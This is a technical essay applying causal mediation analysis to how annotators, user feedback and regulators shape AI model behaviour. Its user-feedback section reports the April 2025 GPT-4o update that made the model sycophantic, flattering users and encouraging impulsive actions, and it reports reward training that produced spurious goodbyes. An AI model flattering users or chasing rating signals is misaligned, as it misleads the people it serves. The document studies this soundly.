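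For a yes-or-no outcome, the error stayed within 0.04 across the range of parameter values the paper treats as plausible, but that can still be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, missing about two thirds of the effect. Parameter values the paper treats as implausible produced a larger error, reported as 0.18 in its text and 0.10 in its table.

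### The annotator version

The same structure can arise when a group influences a model. Let U indicate whether a question is contested. If the group states no wish, annotators rely on their own judgment and favour caution on contested questions. If the group asks for caution, the developer sends annotators instructions, and whether a question is contested no longer affects the labels.

The group's request is also a complaint, which triggers a policy review of the model's answers. On contested questions, the reviewers almost always enforce the annotators' decisions. On other questions, they rely mostly on their own rules. Without a complaint there is no review, and whether a question is contested affects the answer only through the labels.

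The numbers below apply this story to the running example. Thirty per cent of questions are contested, and annotators without instructions favour caution only on those questions.

| | Contested (30%) | Not contested (70%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious labels if the group is indifferent | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cautious labels if the group wants caution | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cautious answers if the group wants caution and labels favour it | 1 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
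| Cautious answers if the group wants caution and labels do not | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Cautious answers if the group is indifferent and labels favour caution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cautious answers if the group is indifferent and labels do not | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An analyst who doesn't know which questions are contested sees only the last column, which repeats the rates of the original example. When the group wants caution, the labels are unrelated to whether a question is contested. Contested questions therefore make up 30 per cent of questions both with and without cautious labels, and the answer rates average out to 0.8 and 0.4. When the group is indifferent, the contested questions are exactly those with cautious labels, but being contested does not affect the answers, so the rates remain 0.3 and 0.2. Even unlimited data, or an experiment that randomised both the group's wish and the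 labels, would produce the same six numbers.

The indirect effect, however, is zero. Under the group's wish but with the labels of an indifferent world, all contested questions would get cautious answers, which contributes 0.30. So would 54 per cent of the other questions, whose labels would not favour caution, which contributes 0.38. Y(1, M(0)) therefore averages 0.68, the rate the group actually achieves, so the NIE is 0.68 − 0.68 = 0 and the NDE is the whole total effect of 0.45. The mediation formula would still give 0.52 for Y(1, M(0)) and 0.16 for the NIE. A developer who relied on it would expect the rate of cautious answers to fall by 16 percentage points after restoring the labels that annotators would have given without the group's request, but the rate would not change.

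The covariance explains the gap. Labels change the rate of cautious answers by 0.93 on contested questions and by 0.17 on the others, an average of 0.4. Labels have the largest effect on the questions that would get cautious labels anyway, so Cov(M(0), D) = 0.3 × 0.93 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The NIE can be zero even without the seemingly odd assumption that the group's request for caution removes cautious labels from some contested questions. Suppose that 30 per cent of questions get cautious labels whatever the group wants, 30 per cent never do, and the request adds cautious labels to the remaining 40 per cent. On those 40 per cent, let 65 per cent of answers be cautious with either kind of label once the group has complained. On the questions that always get cautious labels, let all answers be cautious, falling to 7 per cent if someone changed the labels. On the questions that never do, let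 the rates be 80 per cent with cautious labels and 40 per cent without. The data are again the same as in the original example, but the NIE is zero because the request changes labels only on questions where labels have no average effect on the answer.

The other version of the indirect effect, which holds the group at indifference, remains 0.04 in the contested-question example because it depends on Y(0, m) and M(1), and U affects neither. A trait with the opposite pattern, swaying labels only after a request and answers only without one, would leave the 0.16 correct but could make the 0.04 wrong.

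These examples are extreme because they were built to make the NIE exactly zero. For a trait that a share p of questions have, and that accounts for all of the cross-world dependence, the error is:

p(1 − p) × (difference in the rate of cautious labels under indifference) × (difference in the effect of labels under the group's wish)

In the table, the error is 0.21 × 1 × 0.76 = 0.16. If contested questions were only 40 percentage points more likely to get cautious labels, and the effect of labels were only 30 points larger for those questions, the error would be 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.025. The NIE would then be about 0.135 instead of 0.16. A moderate cross-world confounder would change the estimate but not the conclusion that labels matter.

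An analyst who records which questions are contested can remove the error by adding this trait to the covariates C. The mediation formula gives the correct 0.68 when applied separately to contested and other questions. But a common way of choosing covariates, looking for variables that predict both the labels and the answers within one treatment group, would miss this trait. Among questions on which the group wants caution, the trait does not predict the labels. Among the rest, it does not predict the answers once the labels are known. Analysts should also look for variables that predict the labels in one treatment group and the answers in the other.

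### Two causal models

Whether an analyst may assume cross-world independence depends partly on which causal model they accept. Two models share the same diagram, in which A affects M and both affect Y. Pearl's version turns the diagram into structural equations with independent errors:

M = f(A, ε_M), Y = g(A, M, ε_Y), with ε_M ⟂ ε_Y

ε_M stands for everything else that affects the labels, and ε_Y for everything else that affects the answers. A question keeps the same errors whatever the group wants, so M(0) = f(0, ε_M) varies only with ε_M, and Y(1, m) = g(1, m, ε_Y) varies only with ε_Y. Because the errors are independent, M(0) and Y(1, m) are too, so accepting the model means accepting cross-world independence.

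Robins and Richardson prefer a weaker model than Pearl's, the finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph. It assumes independence only between quantities that belong to the same world, such as Y(1, m) and M(1), or Y(0, m) and M(0). It does not assume that Y(1, m) and M(0) are independent, so it does not identify natural effects without a further assumption. The contested-question example satisfies this model but violates Pearl's, because whether a question is contested is part of both error terms.

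A defender of Pearl can answer that the example merely leaves a variable out of the diagram. If the analyst draws arrows from U to the labels and the answers, the usual graphical rules call for adjusting for U, and that adjustment works. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that Pearl saw cross-world independence as the link that lets researchers combine two experiments, one establishing how the outcome responds to A and M and the other how M responds to A. Without some such link, researchers could never use those experiments to learn about mechanisms.

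Robins and Richardson object that no randomised experiment could reveal that U is missing from the diagram. Robins and Greenland argued that checking cross-world independence would require observing the same unit under both treatments with no carry-over from the first, which is rarely possible with people. Andrews and Didelez accept these criticisms but still consider natural effects useful, provided researchers defend cross-world independence separately from their other assumptions.

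There is more reason to worry about this with group influence on AI systems than in medicine. A gene that affects only the knee before surgery and only the scar afterwards is somewhat hard to imagine. But organisations often switch procedures when someone complains, and a feature of a question that mattered to one set of people can then start to matter to another. However, companies write down many of their procedures, so a researcher with access to the annotators' guide and the rules for policy reviews could check whether both depend on the same features of a question, whereas the biologist would have to discover the gene.

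### Conditions that can replace the assumption

Cross-world independence is sufficient for the mediation formula but not necessary. Robins and Greenland showed that the data identify natural effects if there is no interaction at the level of the individual unit:

Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) = B for every m

B may differ between questions, but for a given question it must be the same whatever the labels. The NDE is then the average of B, which researchers can estimate by holding the labels at either value. For each question, this condition makes the effect of the labels the same under both treatment levels, so D also equals Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). Both of those outcomes belong to the same world as M(0) and are independent of it, so the covariance is zero.

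The interaction in the running example rules this condition out, because the group's wish raises the rate of cautious answers by 0.5 when labels favour caution and by 0.2 when they do not. Even if these averages were equal, the condition could still fail for individual questions. The condition is especially demanding for a yes-or-no outcome, because it requires that no question's answer respond to both the labels and the group's other influence. If the other influence changes an answer whatever the labels, the labels cannot change it too.

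Petersen and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, the *direct effect assumption*, which concerns only averages:

E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | M(0) = m] = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

For m = 1, this means that the group's direct influence under cautious labels has the same average among questions that would get such labels under indifference as among all questions. For m = 0, the same must hold with labels that do not favour caution. If the condition holds for both, the NDE is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, as in the mediation formula. In the contested-question example, the condition fails for both kinds of label. The left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.5 for m = 1, and they are 0.34 and 0.2 for m = 0.

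Petersen's condition is weaker than cross-world independence but no easier to test. If nothing confounds labels and answers under indifference, Y(0, m) has the same average on both sides and cancels. The condition then reduces to E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] = E[Y(1, m)], which again relates answers in one world to labels in another. An analyst would need to know why some questions get cautious labels without any request, and whether those reasons also affect the answers in a policy review.

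Andrews and Didelez also mention a result by Shpitser that uses an additional variable. Suppose all of the group's direct influence runs through the policy review, every complaint leads to a review, and the developer sometimes reviews questions for unrelated reasons. A question reviewed without a complaint has the labels of an indifferent world, but its answer has gone through review, so that answer is Y(1, M(0)). In the contested-question example, 68 per cent of such questions would get cautious answers, and the analyst would correctly conclude that the NIE is zero. This works only if the unrelated reviews fall on questions effectively at random, follow the same rules as reviews after a complaint, and don't change the labels.

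An analyst who accepts none of these conditions can still calculate bounds. According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), the bounds Robins and Richardson derived remain valid when cross-world independence fails, though they may be wider than necessary.

### Adding omitted mediators

Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, argue that violations of cross-world independence come from mediators the analyst left out. Suppose the treatment changes a variable V that affects both M and Y. Then V(0) affects M(0), V(1) affects Y(1, m), and V(0) and V(1) usually share causes, which can make M(0) and Y(1, m) dependent. Lai and colleagues propose that including enough mediators would reduce cross-world bias, much as adjusting for more confounders tends to reduce ordinary confounding bias. This would give researchers specific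 variables to record in place of an abstract assumption. But they argue by analogy and give no simulation or bound on the remaining bias.

The knee example shows why the analogy can fail. Scarring is an omitted mediator, because surgery causes it and it lowers quality of life. If the analyst adds scarring to the model and holds it fixed, U no longer affects quality of life after surgery. But to calculate Y(1, M(0)), the analyst now has to know how scarring with surgery is associated with walking speed without surgery. Both depend on U, and they can't both be observed in the same patient. The cross-world dependence has moved from the outcome to the new mediator. In the annotator example, recording the verdict of each policy review would have the same result. The analyst needs U itself, which is not a mediator because the treatment does not affect it.

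The proposal also needs a strong assumption in the setting Lai and colleagues designed it for, where the analyst measures V. V(0) and V(1) must be independent, a condition they call *weak cross-world independence*. If V is how strict the developer's guide is on a question, strictness after a complaint would have to be unrelated to strictness without one. This is hard to believe when the same people write both versions of the guide. To separate every path through several mediators, the analyst must make a similar assumption about the mediators of interest. Adding mediators can therefore explain some of the dependence, but it also increases the number of cross-world assumptions.

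### Susceptibility markers

Nabi and Benkeser take a different approach and ask what would have to be true for Y(1, M(0)) to involve only one world. Their answer is a *susceptibility marker* S, a trait that exists before treatment and determines what the mediator would be without it. One of their examples concerns the effect of a vaccine on heart inflammation, with infection as the mediator. People with S = 0 never become infected, whether vaccinated or not. People with S = 1 always become infected if unvaccinated. Together these two conditions imply that S = M(0), so that:

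E[Y(a, M(0))] = E[Y(a, 1) | S = 1] × P(S = 1) + E[Y(a, 0) | S = 0] × P(S = 0)

Each average on the right describes what would happen in one world to people with a given baseline trait. The nested quantity is now a weighted average of outcomes that experimenters could produce if they could observe S and control infection.

The marker requires the treatment to work in only one direction. In the vaccine example, vaccination may prevent an infection but can never cause one. For the annotators, the group's request must never turn a cautious label into a permissive one, though it may do the reverse. The contested-question example violates this requirement. The second example, in which the request only adds cautious labels, satisfies it but still has an NIE of zero. So a marker does not guarantee that the mediation formula is correct.

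Nabi and Benkeser state that rewriting the effect does not identify it. To estimate it without observing S, they assume, among other things, that S does not predict the outcome among units with the same treatment, mediator and covariates. Since S is equivalent to M(0), this largely restores the assumption that the marker was meant to avoid. Together with their other conditions, the assumption about S implies that the average of Y(1, m) does not depend on M(0). They do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

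The approach is more useful when someone can observe the marker, because part of the assumption then becomes testable. A developer that labelled its questions before a group began to campaign may have a good approximation of M(0) for every question. Among the questions with cautious labels after the campaign, it could compare the model's answers on those that already had cautious labels with its answers on those that did not. In the second example, the model would answer cautiously on all of the questions that already had cautious labels and on 65 per cent of the others, which would show that the mediation formula is unsafe. The comparison becomes less reliable if annotators' standards changed for other reasons in the meantime, because the old labels are then no longer the ones the questions would have received without the campaign.

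## Users: feedback training and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike annotators, who rate whatever a developer sends them, users decide whether to use a product, what to ask it and whether to rate the answer. A group's preferences can affect all three decisions, so user feedback tends to involve a treatment-induced confounder (L), a variable that the group's preferences change and that affects both the feedback and the model.

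In April 2025, user feedback helped to make ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, *sycophantic*, which the company had not intended. An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

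### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

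Suppose, for example, that the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 3. Flattery lowers the model's combined reward by 1.5 points if the signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, but raises it by 0.5 if they are weighted 0.5 each. Whether the same ratings favour flattery overall can therefore depend on the weights, which OpenAI did not publish.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's evaluations of the combined model were generally good, and in an A/B test, a comparison of versions on live users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It rolled the model out over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing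 instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI used user feedback as a reward signal in training. Thumbs ratings are also among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and it launched the update because the test results were favourable. After the launch, OpenAI monitored user feedback again before deciding to withdraw the update. An analyst who defines the mediator as the reward signal alone would count any influence through the launch decision as direct.

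Neither post breaks down the ratings by social group or says whose ratings favoured agreeable answers, though OpenAI acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit all of its 500 million weekly users. The posts give no figures for how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with memory or data. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that feedback after release can shape a model's behaviour, but it relies on OpenAI's account and does not confirm it independently.

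### How user reactions change a model

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the link from feedback to behaviour more directly. They trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction from users, then used it to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The versions differed only in the weight on this reward, with the weights on helpfulness and safety held fixed. The researchers randomly assigned users to a version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

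| Weight on the Love reward | Love reactions, relative to baseline | Helpfulness score, relative to baseline | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained on the Love reward had a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, sometimes when the user showed no sign of leaving. Users tend to leave a Love at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the training reinforced goodbyes even though they accompany satisfaction without causing it.

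The smaller gain in Love reactions is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 per cent; the interval for the larger gain is about 19 to 37 per cent. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues randomised users but treated each prompt as independent. Still, the change in tone is good evidence that user reactions can alter a model's behaviour, although a cheerful tone is different from telling users they are right. The experiment varied the weight given to reactions but not who gave them, so it cannot show how far any group's preference moved the model.

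*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour closer to sycophancy. It classifies more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could have left the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users rated whole conversations and saw no alternative answers, so the comparison does not prove that they preferred this behaviour.

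A developer's training signal also need not reward what raw feedback rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer) that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit the worrying behaviour, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not make the behaviour much more or less common.

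### Who gives feedback

Users rate very few answers. About 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's messages get a Love reaction, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent.

At such low rates, a group's share of the feedback can differ greatly from its share of the users. If a group makes up 10 per cent of users but rates answers three times as often as other users, it supplies 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25 per cent of the ratings. Product design also affects a group's share of the feedback. Frik and colleagues examined 32 generative AI products that ask for feedback and found that the feedback tools were often hard to discover or unclearly worded. A group whose members are used to such tools will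 find it easier to give feedback.

There is less evidence on which groups these are. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these users, 63 per cent were men and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, but this partly reflects the survey's recruitment, some of which was through technical forums and social media. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that people with limited digital skills or access may be under-represented in feedback data.

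### Attributing a shift to one group

The unit is a model release. A is a group's preference for agreeable answers, M is the aggregate feedback signal and Y is the agreeableness of the released model. L describes who uses the product and what they ask.

The group's preference can change L because people who enjoy agreeable answers may use an agreeable chatbot more, and for more personal matters. L changes M because agreeable answers get more thumbs-up in conversations where people want reassurance, including from users outside the group. L can also change Y without passing through the ratings, for example if the developer trains on recent conversations or adjusts the default personality to suit common uses. This last effect could raise or lower Y. OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and concluded that it should treat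 such uses with great care.

The posts do not show whether the other parts of the April update belong to L. If OpenAI would have changed memory and data whatever the group wanted, those changes are other causes of Y. If it made them because of how the group was using ChatGPT, they are consequences of A.

To attribute part of the April shift to one group, an analyst would need to know what the feedback signal would have been if the group had been indifferent. A record of each rater's group would help but would not be enough. OpenAI could delete the group's ratings and retrain the model, but an indifferent group would still have produced ratings. Its members would have rated some answers differently and asked other questions, and some might not have used ChatGPT at all. Deleting their ratings therefore measures what those ratings contributed to the model, not the natural indirect effect.

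### Why measuring L is not enough

Suppose the analyst has data on many comparable releases and has measured L perfectly. The nested quantity in the NIE, with L written out, is:

Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a, L(a), M(a', L(a')))

L now appears with two values. The path from L straight to the model uses L(a), the user base the group's preference would produce. The path from L through the feedback uses L(a'), the user base of an indifferent world. Even under Pearl's model with independent errors, and with no other confounding, the average of this quantity is a sum over l, l' and m of three factors:

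1. E[Y | A = a, L = l, M = m], the model's average agreeableness for a given user base and feedback signal. The data supply this.
2. P(M = m | A = a', L = l'), the distribution of the feedback signal for a given user base when the group is indifferent. The data supply this too.
3. P(L(a) = l, L(a') = l'), the probability that the same release would have user base l under the preference and l' under indifference. No release shows both values, so the data never supply this.

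The third factor can vary widely, even in a simple case. Suppose personal advice is the main use for 60 per cent of releases when the group prefers agreeable answers and for 40 per cent when it is indifferent. The preference might have turned 20 per cent of releases towards personal advice and left the rest unchanged, or it might have turned 60 per cent towards personal advice and 40 per cent away from it. Both would produce the same data on L.

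Andrews and Didelez trace the problem to the error term in the equation for L. The other causes of a release's user base, such as its price or its competitors, affect both L(a) and L(a'). This breaks cross-world independence, just as the shared causes of an omitted mediator do. Adding L to the covariates does not help, because it compares releases as if l and l' were equal when the group's preference makes them differ.

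Researchers call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who withdraws earlier testimony. Steen and Vansteelandt state the rule using the arrows in a causal diagram: the data can identify an effect along chosen paths only if each arrow out of the treatment carries a single treatment level. Here the arrow from A to L would have to carry a for one path and a' for the other.

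The same structure occurs in medicine. In *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014), the treatment is an HIV drug regimen and the mediator is how closely patients follow it. A toxic regimen can make patients skip doses and also harm them directly, so toxicity is a recanting witness. The usual regression method for mediation still produces an estimate in this case, and nothing in its output indicates the problem.

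### A linear example

The following constructed model makes the errors visible:

L = A + ε_L

M = 0.5A + 0.4L + ε_M

Y = 0.2A + 0.3L + 0.6M + ε_Y

The errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises M by 0.5 directly and by 0.4 through L, or 0.9 in all. Each unit of M raises Y by 0.6, so the true NIE is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The NDE is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50, and the total effect is 1.04.

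| Analysis | A on M | M on Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for L only when estimating the effect of M on Y | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Adjust for L in both regressions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Ignore L | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Ignoring L overstates the effect of M on Y, as omitting the developer's norm did for the labels. Here the excess is 0.3 × 0.4/1.16, or about 0.10. Adjusting for L in both regressions causes the opposite error because it removes the part of the group's influence that runs from L through the feedback, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

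The figure of 0.30 is still correct for a narrower effect, the one along the path A → M → Y alone. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) defines this effect by giving the mediator the value it would have had under A = 0 with the user base of A = 1. L then has only one value, L(1), and the conflict disappears. This may be the more useful number for a developer, since it describes what would happen if the group's members rated answers as an indifferent group would while the user base stayed as it is. The 0.54 requires one user base for the feedback and another for everything else. Identifying the narrower effect still requires untestable assumptions, however. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists a cross-world assumption among the standard conditions.

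Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, also describe treating L and M as a pair of mediators and counting everything that passes through either one as indirect. In the example, this gives an indirect effect of 0.84 and a direct effect of 0.20. The analyst avoids the recanting witness but can no longer say how much of the effect ran through the feedback.

### Linearity and interaction

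The NIE is determinate in the linear model because L(1) and L(0) appear in the nested quantity only as separate, added terms. The average of that quantity therefore depends on the average of each, which can be estimated from the data, and not on how the two are related. If the feedback has more effect when many users seek personal advice, the equation for Y gains an interaction term, say 0.5 × L × M, and the nested quantity then contains the product of L(1) and M(0). Because M(0) depends on L(0), the average of that product depends on the correlation between L(1) and L(0), which cannot be estimated from any data.

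Let ρ stand for this correlation, and let the group's preference shift L by different amounts in different releases, while L keeps the same averages and variances as before. Then:

NIE = 1.19 − 0.2ρ

The total effect is 1.49 whatever ρ is. The NIE is 0.99 if ρ = 1, 1.19 if ρ = 0 and 1.39 if ρ = −1, so the feedback could account for 66 to 93 per cent of the group's influence. In this example, the uncertainty about ρ affects the size of the NIE but not its sign. Halving the interaction would halve the range of the NIE.

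*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that natural effects remain identified in a linear system, even with an L–M interaction, if the treatment changes L by the same amount for every unit with the same covariates. Here that would mean ρ = 1 and an NIE of 0.99. For a continuous L, Andrews and Didelez report a weaker condition from Robins and Richardson called *rank preservation*, which requires that if one release would have a higher L than another under indifference, it would also have a higher L under the group's preference.

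Rank preservation is hard to defend for user bases, because a group's enthusiasm might bring many new users to one chatbot but few to another that started with more. The GPT-4o case is also a reason to doubt the purely linear model, since OpenAI suspects that changes which looked beneficial separately caused sycophancy in combination. If the changes to memory or data were a response to how the group used ChatGPT, their combination with the thumbs signal would be an interaction between L and M.

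### Repeated updates

Developers update their models repeatedly, and users react to the latest version. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new release may change which people use Claude, which of them give feedback and how they behave. In their data, worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, which does not fit a simple effect of the release. More vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, making worrying conversations a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

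A second constructed example shows what such a loop does to an indirect effect. It leaves out L and assumes that each unit of agreeableness in one model raises the next round's feedback signal by 0.5:

Mₜ = 0.5A + 0.5Yₜ₋₁

Yₜ = 0.2A + 0.6Mₜ

Agreeableness starts at 0, and A rises from 0 to 1 before the first release.

| Release | Total effect of A | Part through feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
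| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.495 | 71% |
| After many releases | 0.714 | 0.514 | 72% |

The group's preference does not change after the start, but its effect grows, and so does the share that runs through feedback. Of the 0.45 effect in the second release, 0.06 began outside the feedback channel. The group's other influence made the first model more agreeable, and the second model learned from users' responses to it. An analyst who studies only the second update and holds the first model's behaviour constant would find 0.30 and miss a third of the effect.

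In practice, the earlier model probably also affects the later one by routes other than user feedback. OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly on answers written by existing models, so an agreeable model can pass on its agreeableness even if nobody rates its answers. The first model's behaviour, Y₁, is then a consequence of A that affects both M₂ and Y₂, which makes it a recanting witness for the effect through M₂. Each further release adds another recanting witness. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with habits that last for years. *Does weight mediate the effect of smoking on coronary heart disease?* notes that natural effects generally cannot be estimated without bias when earlier exposure changes later confounders, and uses interventional effects instead.

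Treating the whole history of feedback as one mediator can make identification easier. *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* argues that researchers usually care about the effect through the entire process rather than one measurement, and that effects through certain combinations of paths are sometimes easier to identify than effects through single paths. For a developer, the combined effect would cover everything the group achieved through ratings in any round. But identification would still generally fail if the group had changed the user base, or had made an early model more agreeable by some means other than ratings, because either would affect both later feedback and later models.

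The strength of the loop can also change between releases. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each launch. Both steps would alter how much a given set of ratings changes the model, so an indirect effect estimated from releases before April 2025 may not hold for later ones.

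## Regulators: Chinese models and political questions

A governing party can order companies to change how their models answer, without having to persuade annotators or users. China's government did this in the summer of 2023 with its Interim Measures for generative AI. Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) compares how Chinese and other models answer 145 questions about Chinese politics.

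### Refusals, length and accuracy

Pan and Xu took their topics from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. The questions cover dissidents, protests, Tibet, Taiwan, Xi Jinping and the charity law. Nearly every model received each question in 100 separate conversations. A response counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know".

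The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, rounded and averaged over the settings at which each model ran.

| Model | Developed in | Refusals | Characters per answer, without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% | 340 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36% | 410 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% | 250 | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% | 450 | 9% |
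| Llama2-uncensored (2023) | US | 3% | 330 | not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | US | 2% | 390 | 10% |
| Llama2 (2023) | US | 1% | 320 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | US | 0% | 520 | 7% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | US | 0% | 980 | 8% |

The refusals separate the two groups completely. The Chinese models average about 35 per cent and the others about 1 per cent.

The evidence on response length is weaker. With refusals included, BaiChuan's responses averaged 172 characters, the lowest average of any model. With refusals excluded, the Chinese models still wrote less on average, but mainly because GPT-4o wrote so much. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote more than GPT-4 and both versions of Llama2.

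The Chinese models also differ in accuracy. Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were completely wrong much more often than GPT-3.5, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were not significantly worse than GPT-3.5 and did slightly better than GPT-4. Some of the errors look like censorship, such as an answer that praised lawful management of the internet instead of describing internet censorship. Others could be ordinary hallucinations by a model with limited knowledge. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

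Pan and Xu think regulation may be an important factor in the differences, but they caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation causes them. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023, so the percentages describe systems that their developers have since replaced.

### The path through regulation

The unit is again a model release. A is 1 if the governing party where the developer works wants silence on these questions and 0 if it is indifferent. M is 1 if the model must meet political content rules and obtain approval before release, and Y is its refusal rate. The NIE is the part of the party's effect on refusals that runs through the rules.

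Article 17 of the rules requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration. The CAC also audits how models respond to politically sensitive queries.

M = 1 may not mean the same thing for every model. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters. A model approved in 2023 and one approved after that campaign may have faced quite different demands, which makes the consistency assumption less plausible.

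The effect of A is even harder to identify. No one can observe a China whose governing party is indifferent to political speech, so the American models have to serve as the comparison. They differ from the Chinese models in language, customers, computing resources and much else, any of which could confound the effect. Pan and Xu used two further comparisons to address these differences.

### What the language and sensitivity comparisons rule out

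Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. (They did not test Ernie Bot in English.) This counts against the explanation that refusals come mainly from censored Chinese text, which a model draws on when questioned in Chinese, because a model would then refuse much more often in Chinese than in English.

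But a model uses the same parameters for all languages, so what it learns from Chinese text, including what to avoid, can carry over to its English answers. The comparison also does not remove the effect of commercial caution, because a company that wants to stay out of politics has reason to do so in both languages.

The other comparison uses 30 of the 145 questions that Pan and Xu judged less sensitive, such as those on the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between the groups shrank. Response lengths were also similar, except for GPT-4o's. If Chinese models were simply less capable, or more inclined to refuse questions of any kind, the gap should have persisted.

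This comparison is less informative about training text than it appears. Pan and Xu checked their choice of less sensitive topics by searching Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to see how much information was available on them. The 30 questions therefore concern subjects that companies have less reason to censor and that Chinese text covers better. We would expect fewer refusals on them whether refusals come from company censorship or from gaps in the training text, particularly since "I do not know" counts as a refusal. Commercial caution would also produce this pattern, because it would concentrate on sensitive topics.

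Together, the comparisons make it unlikely that general technical weakness explains most of the gap. But they do not separate the effect of the rules from the effects of censored text or business motives, as identifying the NIE requires.

### Positivity

The main obstacle is that the rules and the party's preference always occur together.

| | Under the rules (M = 1) | Free of the rules (M = 0) |
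|---|---|---|
| Party wants silence (A = 1) | about 35% refusals | no public service |
| Party indifferent (A = 0) | no model | about 1% refusals |

The missing figure in the top right cell is the refusal rate that Chinese models would have if the party influenced them in every way except through the rules. The NIE is 35 per cent minus that rate. If the rate were 1 per cent, the rules would account for the entire gap of about 34 points, but if it were 30 per cent, they would account for only about 5. The answers that Pan and Xu collected are compatible with both rates.

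The other version of the NIE, with A held at 0, needs the bottom left cell, which is also empty, so the data here identify neither version. In the annotator example, where labels always favoured caution when the group wanted it, the data could still identify one of them.

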